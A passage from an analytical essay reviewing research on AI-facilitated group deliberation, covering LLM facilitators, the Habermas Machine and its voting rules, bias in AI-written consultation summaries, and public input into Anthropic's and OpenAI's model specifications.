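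The relay hid the junior's low status by attributing her argument to a speaker the seniors respected even less. Some participants in a forum on AI will distrust the technology from the start, and they might discount a model's objections at least as heavily.

The number of messages juniors sent didn't change. They typed more with the relay, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. About 80% of final decisions followed the seniors' preference, although a three-to-one majority would usually have won even without a difference in rank. Only 12 juniors tried each kind of help, so the exact scores are uncertain. The result for counterarguments resembles that of the charity experiment, since in both the participants with the least say were happier but still mostly lost.

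### Private reflection before a discussion

A model can also help participants before they meet, when they can't yet influence each other. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities. Some discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All the participants then discussed the policy by text in 391 groups of three, without a facilitator.

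The researchers scored each message for qualities such as justification and respect for counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored moderately higher, and about 62% of them beat the median group that had watched the video. The chatbot mainly helped groups whose members disagreed. Writing alone did not significantly improve scores on average. It seemed to help mainly the people who already made the best contributions, while the chatbot's effect appeared across the whole range of scores.

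That last pattern is exploratory, but it is encouraging for anyone worried about dominance, because exercises that helped only the articulate would widen the gap. However, another copy of the chatbot's underlying model scored the messages, and it may have given higher scores to a style the chatbot had encouraged. Checks against a different model and human readers reduce this concern but don't remove it. The scoring scheme also gives credit for formal justification, which Young and Sanders regarded as a test that suits the privileged.

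The timing of opinion change is more relevant to influence. By the end, people in all three conditions had changed their opinions by about the same amount, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale, but those who used the chatbot had made more of that change before they met anyone.

| Average change | Before the discussion | During the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.42 | 0.55 |
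| Irrelevant video | 0.24 | 0.70 |

People who had already thought through their position may have been harder for a confident speaker to persuade. But the study did not record who influenced whom, and members' opinions converged more in the chatbot groups (by 0.56 points, compared with 0.37 after the video). Greater convergence could come from members understanding each other better or giving way more readily.

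The chatbot might also have replaced one source of undue influence with another. Li and colleagues found no sign of this, since opinions moved in the same direction in all three conditions. They tested only three policies, none about chatbots, so an organiser who used a chatbot to prepare people for a debate on chatbots would need to check for undue influence again.

### Rules learned from recorded discussions

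The facilitators described so far followed instructions that researchers had written by hand, but Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, derived theirs from recorded conversations. Each of 144 three-person groups debated a policy, bargained over money and chose a charity with an LLM facilitator, producing 432 conversations. A language model extracted lessons from the transcripts, participants' ratings and outcomes, and turned them into rules. Another model compared messages written under successive versions of the rules, and the researchers had checked its judgements against those of human annotators. The final version had 53 rules.

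Many of the rules concern when the facilitator should keep quiet. It should not interrupt a rapid exchange or reopen an agreement the group has already made. Under other rules, it should invite quieter members specifically, and ask questions rather than offer numerical templates that could anchor the decision. The last rule targets the kind of steering that Parisi and colleagues suspected.

Liu and colleagues then used the rules in 462 new conversations. The facilitator wrote 29% fewer words than the hand-instructed one had. Participants reported less friction and anger (1.42 on a five-point scale, down from 1.60) and were very slightly more comfortable speaking. They did not feel significantly more heard. Agreement on a charity fell from 88.2% to 83.8%, and valid deals in the bargaining task fell from 84.6% to 76.8%, though neither drop was statistically significant.

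The new groups took part in a later study, so some of these results could come from differences between the two sets of people. The researchers describe the new facilitator as fairer because members of the same group gave more similar ratings of their experience. That is a weak sign of equality, since four or five people can be equally content while one of them does all the talking. Neither study reported how evenly members shared the conversation or included groups without a facilitator, so it is unclear whether the new rules reduce dominance or steering. The rules' main advantage for a public body may be that anyone can read them. The model also cites the rules behind each decision to speak or stay silent, which would help an outside auditor.

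### From text chat to a spoken assembly

Participants in all of these experiments communicated by text, usually as anonymous strangers who chatted for five to twenty minutes. In the Snohomish assembly, people met in person for about 40 hours and knew who worked in AI.

A facilitator that speaks uses up the group's time. GPT-4o's messages in the city task averaged 79 words, and each group received about seven. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, reading them aloud would take nearly four of the ten minutes. A spoken facilitator would have to be much briefer and would need to judge from a pause whether someone had finished or was still searching for a word.

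There is little direct evidence about AI facilitation of spoken discussion. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) describes a program that gave people feedback before a meeting. One participant said they then "tried to let other members speak more". The researchers suggest a small-to-moderate improvement in the balance of speaking time, but they studied only seven teams. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) argues that an AI voice could be good at managing turns, which depends on timing, but that participants may defer to the way it frames the subject. A summary spoken by whoever is running the meeting may sound like the official version, whereas a summary on a screen is one message among many that people can scroll past.

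A facilitator that treats everyone alike could also fail to even out speaking time when some participants visibly outrank others. *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy* (2025) tested a robot in spoken groups made up of a superior and subordinates. When the robot treated all participants the same way, speaking time was no more equal than when it stayed still. The title suggests that it did better when it treated the superior differently. An assembly would find that hard to copy because its members have no formal ranks. The organisers would have to decide whether an engineer or a retired judge counted as a superior, and justify the decision to that person.

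The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that equal speaking time is a good goal. When the robot did nothing, subordinates were less satisfied in groups that shared speaking time more equally. Some people evidently find it stressful to speak in front of a boss, and a facilitator that keeps calling on them may add to that stress without giving them more influence.

### Who would join a discussion run by AI

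A facilitator can also affect the result by influencing who turns up. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans chosen to match the adult population. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in a public deliberation, such as summarising arguments or detecting disruption. The researchers randomly described three as the work of AI and three as the work of people, and asked how interested respondents would be in taking part.

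Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, against an average of about 4. This gap was small, roughly 0.15 standard deviations, but it was much larger for people who were more concerned about AI's risks. According to the study's estimates, someone whose concern was one standard deviation above average would lose about 0.47 points of interest, while someone equally far below average would lose only about 0.13.

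An AI facilitator may put off the people with the strongest reservations about AI. Organisers could accept this on most subjects, but in a forum on how AI should behave, it would distort the result before anyone spoke. Suppose that half of the public is worried about AI and that 40% of each half would normally accept an invitation. If an AI facilitator reduces acceptance among the worried to 36%, they will make up about 47% of participants instead of half. Weighting by age, gender and education would not correct this.

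Respondents were only imagining an event, and stated interest is a poor guide to attendance. Parisi and colleagues' participants had used an LLM facilitator and mostly liked it, but they had signed up for online studies and may have been more comfortable with technology than most people. Organisers could measure the effect on attendance by mentioning the AI facilitator in a random half of the invitations. They could also ask everyone they contact about their attitude to AI, and weight the results or invite more people who are worried about it.

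### Floor share, influence and steering

In studies that measured the balance of words or turns, LLM facilitators hardly changed it. Alsobay and colleagues did show that a facilitator can persuade more people to contribute something, which is probably the best reason to use one. A prompt devoted to equal participation might do better in groups of eight to ten, where more people can stay silent.

None of these experiments traced whose opinions moved toward whose, so they provide even less evidence on influence. The indirect signs are discouraging. Groups saw quiet members' facts and still chose the option they had first favoured, and seniors ignored a junior's arguments when a model delivered them. A facilitator could ask the group to answer a neglected point before moving on, which would affect how people listen as well as who speaks. To test this, researchers would need members' private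 opinions from before and after the discussion, and some measure of each member's status.

The charity experiment gives reason for concern about steering but doesn't settle how large the effect is. The remedies for human moderators also apply to language models, and some are easier to carry out. An organiser can't expect 50 human moderators to behave identically when given identical instructions, but can assign different models and prompts to different groups and leave a few groups without a facilitator. If the groups reach different conclusions on the same question, the organiser will know that part of the result came from the facilitator, and roughly how much.

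## AI-written summaries and group statements

An organiser can also replace live discussion with an AI mediator, a language model that collects views participants have written in private and drafts a statement on the group's behalf. Participants then can't interrupt each other, hold the floor or defer to an engineer in the room. Some views will still count for more than others, because a statement of a hundred words can't include everything that five people wrote, let alone five thousand.

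### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works like a mediator who meets each party separately and then proposes a text. One round takes about 15 minutes.

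1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, judging by what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The software repeats this process to produce several winning statements.
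5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks one.
6. Each participant privately criticises the winner. The model drafts revised statements, the software runs its simulated elections again, and the participants rank the results. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind model. The researchers trained them further on statements and rankings from earlier participants.

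### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 British adults, mostly recruited through an online research platform, who deliberated in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. Mediators received instructions and could earn a large bonus for statements the group preferred.

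Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, and this comparison left out the critique stage. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but participants endorsed them more strongly even after adjustment for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. There was no significant difference in the panel's ratings of two qualities that matter more here, whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly and whether they included the minority's view.

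Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much weight the machine gave minority opinions. They used software that converts text into numbers to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then found the weighted average of the members' positions that best matched each group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. If the majority stood at 0.80 on the line and the minority at 0.20, that rise would move the statement from about 0.63 to 0.58.

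This is good evidence that the machine didn't write only for the majority. But the line measures only how far a text leans for or against a proposal, so a statement could be in the right place and still leave out the minority's reason for objecting. The analysis also groups people by opinion rather than by status or writing skill, so one fluent member could account for most of a minority's weight without the analysis showing it.

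The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, so the minority complains, and the revision then takes those complaints into account. In a separate experiment with 245 people, participants ranked revised statements higher when the model had received their critiques than when it hadn't. Revising in response to critiques could favour people who complain forcefully over those who don't object to a bad sentence.

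Taking part also moved groups toward agreement. The gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question widened by about eight points on average, but it stayed the same when people only read and rated each other's opinions. In groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

In a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, groups' opinions often shifted in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the lean of the machine's statements and the direction of these shifts. But the estimate was positive (0.11, standard error 0.07), so some steering is still possible, as it is with live facilitators.

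*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared AI and human mediators who talked to people privately before a negotiation. Participants in both groups felt about equally well prepared, but 36.6% of the AI's messages contained affirming content, compared with 18.9% of the humans'. After these conversations, people who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. A mediator that often affirms people in private may make a compromise harder to reach.

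### Five people, three statements

Suppose five participants have given their views on romantic chatbots, and the model drafts three statements:

- A: A chatbot may play a romantic partner for any adult who asks.
- B: It may do so, but must regularly remind the user that it is a program.
- C: It may never do so.

| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
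| 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 5 | B | C | A |

Participants 4 and 5 want the reminders and would rather have a ban than no safeguards. The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every other one wins. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A is the group's statement.

The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B becomes the group's statement. Everyone wrote in private and every ranking counted equally, but the person who chose the voting rule decided whether the reminders went into the text.

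Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that the Schulze method is a poor way to find common ground because a slight majority can override everyone else. They point out that the finding about minority weight is an average over many groups, so it does not guarantee the minority any weight in a particular group.

They would instead let each coalition block statements in proportion to its size. A coalition with 40% of the members could block a statement if all of them preferred more than 60% of the candidate statements to it. Participants 4 and 5 both prefer B and C, two-thirds of the candidates, to A, so they can block A. All five prefer B to C, so together they can block C, which leaves B as the only statement that no coalition can block.

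The choice of candidates matters as much as the rule. Suppose the model also drafts A*, a slightly clumsier version of A that everyone ranks just below it. B and C are now only half of the candidates, which is too few for participants 4 and 5 to block A. The other three participants are 60% of the group, so they can block B if they all prefer more than 40% of the candidates to it. They do, because they prefer A and A*, which are half of the candidates. The group's statement becomes A, although nobody has changed their mind. A now also wins under the points rule, by 11 points to 9.

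The Schulze method chooses A with or without the extra draft. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule with this stability so that near-identical statements wouldn't split the vote. Chooi and colleagues reply that the stability can backfire. If the model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable, the insulting one wins whenever a slight majority prefers it. Under the blocking rule, even a small minority could stop it. Chooi and colleagues accept that organisers would have to choose the source of the drafts carefully, since it determines how much each coalition can block. Their tests used preferences that ChatGPT had generated for invented people, so it is unclear how often the rules would choose different statements in real groups.

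### Predicted votes and missing drafts

The Habermas Machine's first elections use predicted votes, and one wrong prediction can change the winner. Suppose three of five participants prefer statement A to statement B. If the model wrongly predicts that one of those three prefers B, B wins by three votes to two under the Schulze method. Participants can correct this error only if they see A some other way. According to Chooi and colleagues, participants rank four statements, each the winner among 16 drafts, so they see at most 4 of the 64 drafts.

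In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), several of whom developed the machine, accept that the model could misjudge people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. The final text would then favour articulate people, as meetings often do. The team also says that the original system prevented exact duplicates among the drafts but did nothing else to ensure they were diverse.

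Two studies suggest that models writing on their own draw on a narrow range of arguments. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by models from several companies on 195 New York Times debates. Among the people's main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In *DOCKET* (2026), researchers asked models how proposed American regulations should change. The models mostly repeated points that government and industry commenters had made, and rarely those of labour unions, advocates or individuals. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person didn't help. An AI mediator has participants' opinions to work from, so its drafts should be more varied, but it may still use familiar arguments when it explains or reconciles those opinions.

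The instructions given to an AI also affect what it writes. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) traced a pro-life lean in text written by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, largely to one guideline in its prompt. Without that guideline, the lean was no longer statistically significant. Whoever writes an AI mediator's prompt may have more influence than a talkative participant, because the prompt can affect every group at once instead of one small group.

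### Whose views survive a summary

In a large consultation, organisers may ask a model to summarise what people wrote, without holding a vote. Recent tests have checked whether such summaries omit minorities, and whether they are affected by writing style or by who the writer appears to be.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. Another 4,500 people rated summaries, and the researchers trained a small model on those ratings to do the remaining scoring. Its scores correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (about 0.48), but more closely than those of general-purpose models.

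For two of the questions, about tariffs and how AI changes people's lives, the researchers gathered 1,000 opinions per question and asked the writers whether most Americans would disagree with them. On a scale from 0 to 1, summaries represented these self-described minorities less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For randomly chosen sets of opinions, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002. By comparison, the best and worst models differed by about 0.07 in overall quality. Many people who felt they were in a minority wrote tentatively, which may have made their views easier to overlook. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference, so coming first did not bring the advantage that speaking first can bring in a meeting.

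For its national AI strategy, Canada's government collected more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people and processed them using several language models, with human review. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) checked the official six-sentence summaries on two topics, education and trust, against 5,253 sets of responses. Software scored how closely each person's text matched the meaning of the closest summary sentence, and the average was 0.51 for education and 0.53 for trust. When six randomly chosen responses replaced the summary, the averages were 0.57 and 0.58.

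That comparison is less damning than it sounds, because members of the public write more like each other than like civil servants, and a whole response can make more points than one sentence. Mahajan also classes 16.9% and 15.3% of people as effectively excluded because they scored more than one standard deviation below the average. About 16% of a normal distribution falls below that line, so these totals are weak evidence of exclusion. The differences between groups of similar responses are more informative.

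| Group of responses | Topic | Share below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 40.3% |
| Rejection of AI | Trust | 33.0% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 0.7% |
| Workforce skills | Education | 0.0% |
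| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 0.0% |

The summaries tended to represent people hostile to AI poorly, and leaving them out could seriously mislead anyone writing rules for AI. But the pattern is less consistent than Mahajan suggests. The education summary covered sceptics about AI in schools well. The trust summary mentioned strong scepticism in its last sentence, but missed half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation. Officials also reviewed the models' work, so the audit can't show whether the models or the officials caused the omissions.

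Style also seemed to matter. After adjustment for other features of the text, the shortest fifth of responses scored nearly 0.04 lower, and assertive responses about 0.02 higher. The evidence that confident writing has an advantage, as confident talkers do in a meeting, is weak, because hedged responses also scored slightly higher and short texts give the software less to match.

Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, changed the apparent writer of a comment while keeping its words the same, much as the mock-jury experiments on anger did. They attached names suggesting different races and sexes, and an occupation of either financial analyst or street vendor, to 182 public comments on American environmental rules. Eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta produced over 106,000 summaries.

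Gender had no effect, and the effects of race were inconsistent. When the comment appeared to come from a street vendor, the summary was about 1% less similar in meaning to the original and its language was 0.7 school grades simpler. The size of this effect varied between companies. Adding spelling and grammar mistakes changed almost nothing, but models preserved more of the meaning of well-argued comments.

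The length of the occupation names may explain part of the difference. "Financial analyst" has three more syllables than "street vendor", and the readability formula counts syllables, so one mention in a 100-word summary would raise its score by about 0.35 grades, half of the reported gap. The effect on meaning is also tiny, far smaller than the effects of status in some experiments with live groups. With only two occupations, the study can't show whether the models respond to social standing in general.

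### The developers' case and their critics

The developers mainly argue that AI mediation can combine equality with scale. Private writing removes the pressure to please others, and the machine drafts in seconds a statement that takes a person minutes. Anyone can inspect the voting rule, and organisers can change it to give minorities more protection. For large groups, Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose working in layers. A thousand people would form 100 groups of ten, and the machine would draft a statement for each group. It would then combine the statements ten at a time, first into ten and then into one. Participants could check the text at each stage. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and an opinion held by one person in ten could be lost from every group's statement in the first layer.

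Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that seeking consensus may conflict with deliberation, even on Habermas's own theory, in which discussion shouldn't aim for agreement. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the training data, the target and the method of aggregation all build in a view of what deliberation is for. The romantic-chatbot example supports this, since the choice between A and B depends on whether the organiser cares more about majority rule or about avoiding strong objections.

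Others think the machine leaves out too much of deliberation. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) describes an event where the philosopher Jose L. Marti asked whether the machine helps people reason with one another or only refines existing agreement. Tessler conceded that the method is "minimally deliberative". Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. These objections matter for dominance because the machine also blocks some legitimate influence. For example, a nurse who knows how patients misread medicine labels can't answer another member's question, and her point reaches the group only if the model includes it.

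A broader objection concerns power. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises accounts of democracy in which cool reasoning replaces political conflict. Lazar and Manuali, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions but use them to strengthen informal public debate. A company's consultation on chatbot behaviour falls somewhere between formal decisions and informal debate, because it isn't an election but its results may shape rules that affect many people who never took part.

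### Approval, dissent and second opinions

Asking participants to approve the text is the best check on a model that misstates their views. Under the Snohomish assembly's 80% threshold, statement A would need four votes out of five, so it would fail if participants 4 and 5 rejected it. But people can't approve a draft they never saw, and a vague statement is easy to approve. Organisers should therefore ask each person whether the text includes their view, separately from whether they agree with it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which favours this use of AI, likewise recommends that evaluators measure the quality of deliberation rather than users' satisfaction. In a consultation with thousands of responses, a random sample of respondents could check the text.

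Dissenting notes help when a text is accurate about the majority but leaves out everyone else. Participants 4 and 5 could add a note to statement A saying that they would accept romantic chatbots with reminders. A company would then know that they object to the missing safeguard rather than to the whole idea. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that AI could help write such notes. Dissenters should at least have the final say on the wording, since a model's wording may be what they object to.

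Using several models can expose a fault specific to one company's model or one prompt, such as the guideline behind Grok's lean, but it does little about faults that models share. All 18 models in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* represented self-described minorities less well than other people, and models from different companies tend to produce the same arguments. So if five models all leave out a point, that is weak evidence that the point was unimportant.

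Removing names and occupations before a model reads the responses would deal with the street-vendor effect, but it could also remove useful information, such as that a comment about medicines comes from a nurse. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose showing participants the model's predictions of their votes and letting them correct any that are wrong. Organisers can also run the same rankings through a second voting rule with very little extra work. If the winner changes, they should give the company both statements and the rankings, because the group hasn't settled on either statement.

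## From participants' answers to the text of a specification

The fifth premise is that a result skewed by dominant speakers reaches the specification. This requires that what participants say affects the wording of a rule. In the experiment that provides the best-documented example of this, participants never spoke to each other, so any undue influence on the text must have come from something other than conversation.

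### A constitution by public vote

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the experiment. It used Polis, open-source software for large written consultations. Polis shows participants one short statement at a time, and they vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also submit statements for others to vote on. The software sorts participants into opinion groups based on their votes.

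A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months, because people without that background had submitted confused or irrelevant statements during pilots. This requirement probably overrepresented people who were already interested in AI. The researchers assumed the bias would be small because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but far fewer had probably both read about AI and talked about it recently.

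The text then went through five stages.

1. The organisers wrote 21 "seed" statements to show participants what a usable rule looked like.
2. Participants voted on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. In total they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicated, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.
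4. The researchers ranked these by how well each opinion group liked them, and kept the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas. They had counted the same number in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training, which produced 75 principles.

The ranking in the fourth stage used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis had found two opinion groups, A and B, so a statement's score was

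score = (share of A who agree) × (share of B who agree)

The cut-off was 0.723. Suppose group A contains 80% of the participants. A statement supported by 98% of A and 65% of B has 91% support overall, but it scores 0.64 and fails. Another statement, supported by 90% of A and 85% of B, has slightly less support overall, 89%, but scores 0.77 and passes.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a legal paper from 2026, objects that the process amounts to "rule by the majority", because the chosen principles also govern the model when dissenters use it. Any single set of rules would govern dissenters too, but this score gives a small opinion group much more protection than an ordinary vote would. The protection covers only minorities that vote alike on many statements. Blind participants, for example, would have had no such protection if they were spread evenly across both groups.

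The score also removes statements that divide people. One seed statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and the score excluded both. The finished constitution doesn't settle that conflict, and the researchers left trade-offs between its principles to the model.

### Influence without a speaking turn

A few prolific writers could, in theory, dominate a written process. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with about 113,000 participants and found that only 15.8% had written a statement. The rest only voted on statements from the organisers and this minority. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) found that, among the same people, participation was much more concentrated in an optional written forum than in face-to-face discussion.

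Huang and colleagues don't report how many of their participants wrote statements. The total averages slightly more than one statement per participant, compared with about one for every three in Gelauff's collection, so either writing was unusually common or some people wrote a lot. Anyone could find out, because the researchers published the anonymised data and, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Export* page, Polis's standard export counts each participant's statements.

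Even a participant who writes a great many statements has less power than someone who holds the floor in a meeting. She can influence what people vote on, but she can't wear them down, because they can reject each statement in a second and moderators delete her repetitions.

The order in which people see statements probably matters more. Polis chooses the next statement by a weighted lottery, and part of the weight is the square of the statement's estimated agreement rate. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with would be 121 times as likely to appear as one that everyone disagreed with, if both divided the opinion groups equally. A statement may also rarely appear again if its first few readers pass on it. Standard Polis used this formula in 2023, but the experiment used a modified version. Statements that people disagree with would have failed anyway, so the formula mainly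 disadvantages unfamiliar or difficult ideas that people need time to understand.

The organisers influenced the constitution through the seed statements. Huang and colleagues thought these were unlikely to have made a material difference, because only the first few voters would have seen mostly seeds. However, nine of the 21 seeds are recognisable in the finished public constitution, either almost word for word or as part of a merged principle, so about an eighth of its principles began with the organisers. Five of the nine came from Anthropic's own constitution, including the one against torture, slavery and cruelty.

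Voters don't seem to have favoured the seeds. Nine of the 21 passed (43%), compared with a little under half of all statements, since the cut-off was slightly above the median score. In Gelauff's collection, 70.1% of the organisers' opening statements won majority agreement, compared with 84.2% of participants' own. Organisers may choose more divisive statements on purpose, but these figures aren't evidence that people defer to organisers. The organisers' advantage is that their ideas are certain to reach a vote.

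Moderators had more power to exclude ideas. They removed about three-quarters of the submitted statements, while organisers in Gelauff's collection rejected roughly 45%. Many of the removed statements were duplicates or nonsense, but some removals required judgement. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) says that the Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria set in advance, and acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with the results. One excluded statement was that AI should report illegal activity, which the researchers considered impossible for the model. That was a fair description of a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent that can send email could report a crime.

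### How merging changed the weight of ideas

The people who merged the statements also decided, perhaps without meaning to, how much each subject would count. They turned 13 public statements under "reliability, factuality, honesty" into eight principles, and three under "accessibility for disabilities" into one. If training uses every principle equally often, the model receives eight times as much instruction about honesty as about disability, although the honesty principles came from only about four times as many statements.

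There may be good reasons for that, since "admit to flaws" and "never provide misinformation" are different demands, while the three statements on disability meant nearly the same thing. But someone who considered physical access and patience with disabled users to be separate ideas would have produced a different constitution from the same votes. Anthropic's researchers debated whether to keep duplicates, which would have preserved more of the majority's emphasis, and later said they weren't sure they had chosen correctly.

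Rewording also changed what some rules required. Participants had supported the idea that AI should never control, rule or lead humans. In the constitution, this prohibition became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". A response that breaks the original rule can therefore still be chosen if the alternative is worse. This change came from the training method, which needed comparisons, rather than from anyone's opinion.

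Three people merged the statements independently and then settled their differences by consensus. This protects against one person's quirks, but not against assumptions that all three shared. They also published a table of what they had merged. It lists two statements about asking users for clarification beside the principle on accepting people of different races, ages and religions. These were apparently copied from another row, so a reader can't tell which public statements led to that principle.

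### Did the public's constitution change Claude?

Huang and colleagues trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the difference was particularly large for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

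So changing a constitution's wording can change a model's behaviour, and a skew in the wording could too. The experiment can't show how closely behaviour follows wording, because the researchers had no direct measure of whether a model followed its principles. They also trained both models on the same prompts, some of which had little to do with the public's principles.

These were research models, but Anthropic also adopted one principle from the experiment in its main product. The model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, says that the company added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution and credits this research. This is a documented route from public statements to a working specification, although a narrow one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, concludes that efforts to democratise alignment "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted",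 and a single principle is little evidence against that conclusion.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains its reasoning. The document credits Anthropic's staff, several Claude models and outside reviewers. In its announcement, Anthropic says it asked external experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback, but it mentions no public consultation. It expects to consult experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions, and hopes an outside community of critics will develop. The legal publication Lawfare questioned whether such critics would have any real authority to amend the text.

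Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page reports a study, published in March 2026, in which nearly 81,000 Claude users, far more people than took part in 2023, described their hopes and fears about AI. The company says that its research on social effects leads to changes in Claude's behaviour, but the page doesn't link this study to any clause of the constitution. The participants had chosen to use Claude, so their answers can't stand in for the public's.

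The new format also makes the public's contribution harder to trace. In 2023 a reader could compare 75 short principles with the statements behind them, but a paragraph that weighs several considerations may reflect a public concern even if no single sentence matches that concern.

### Ranking answers alone

OpenAI's 2025 study did not allow even the limited contact between participants that Polis does. The participants were a little over 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and scored the answers against short criteria. They could also write their own criteria.

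Participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI gave the Spec to GPT-5 Thinking and had the model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is less informative than it sounds. It probably refers to pairs of answers. Each set of four answers contains six pairs, so random rankings would agree on three of them on average, while 80% agreement means just under five. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranker on data related to human preferences. The ranker may have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people like, regardless of what the Spec said. Running it without the Spec, or with an altered one, would show how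 much of the agreement came from the Spec.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted amendments and kept those that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as the importance participants placed on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher couldn't read the responses of a much larger group as closely.

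OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, where it also considered safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants couldn't see from single conversations, such as mass political manipulation. It adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It was least likely to adopt changes to the rules with the highest authority. The participants never approved the final wording, and OpenAI concedes that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

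Participants in this study could not talk over one another, but they did not necessarily have equal influence. Someone who reviewed 20 requests supplied four times as many rankings as someone who reviewed five, which could have given them more influence unless OpenAI corrected for it. A researcher reading the explanations may also find the fluent ones more persuasive.

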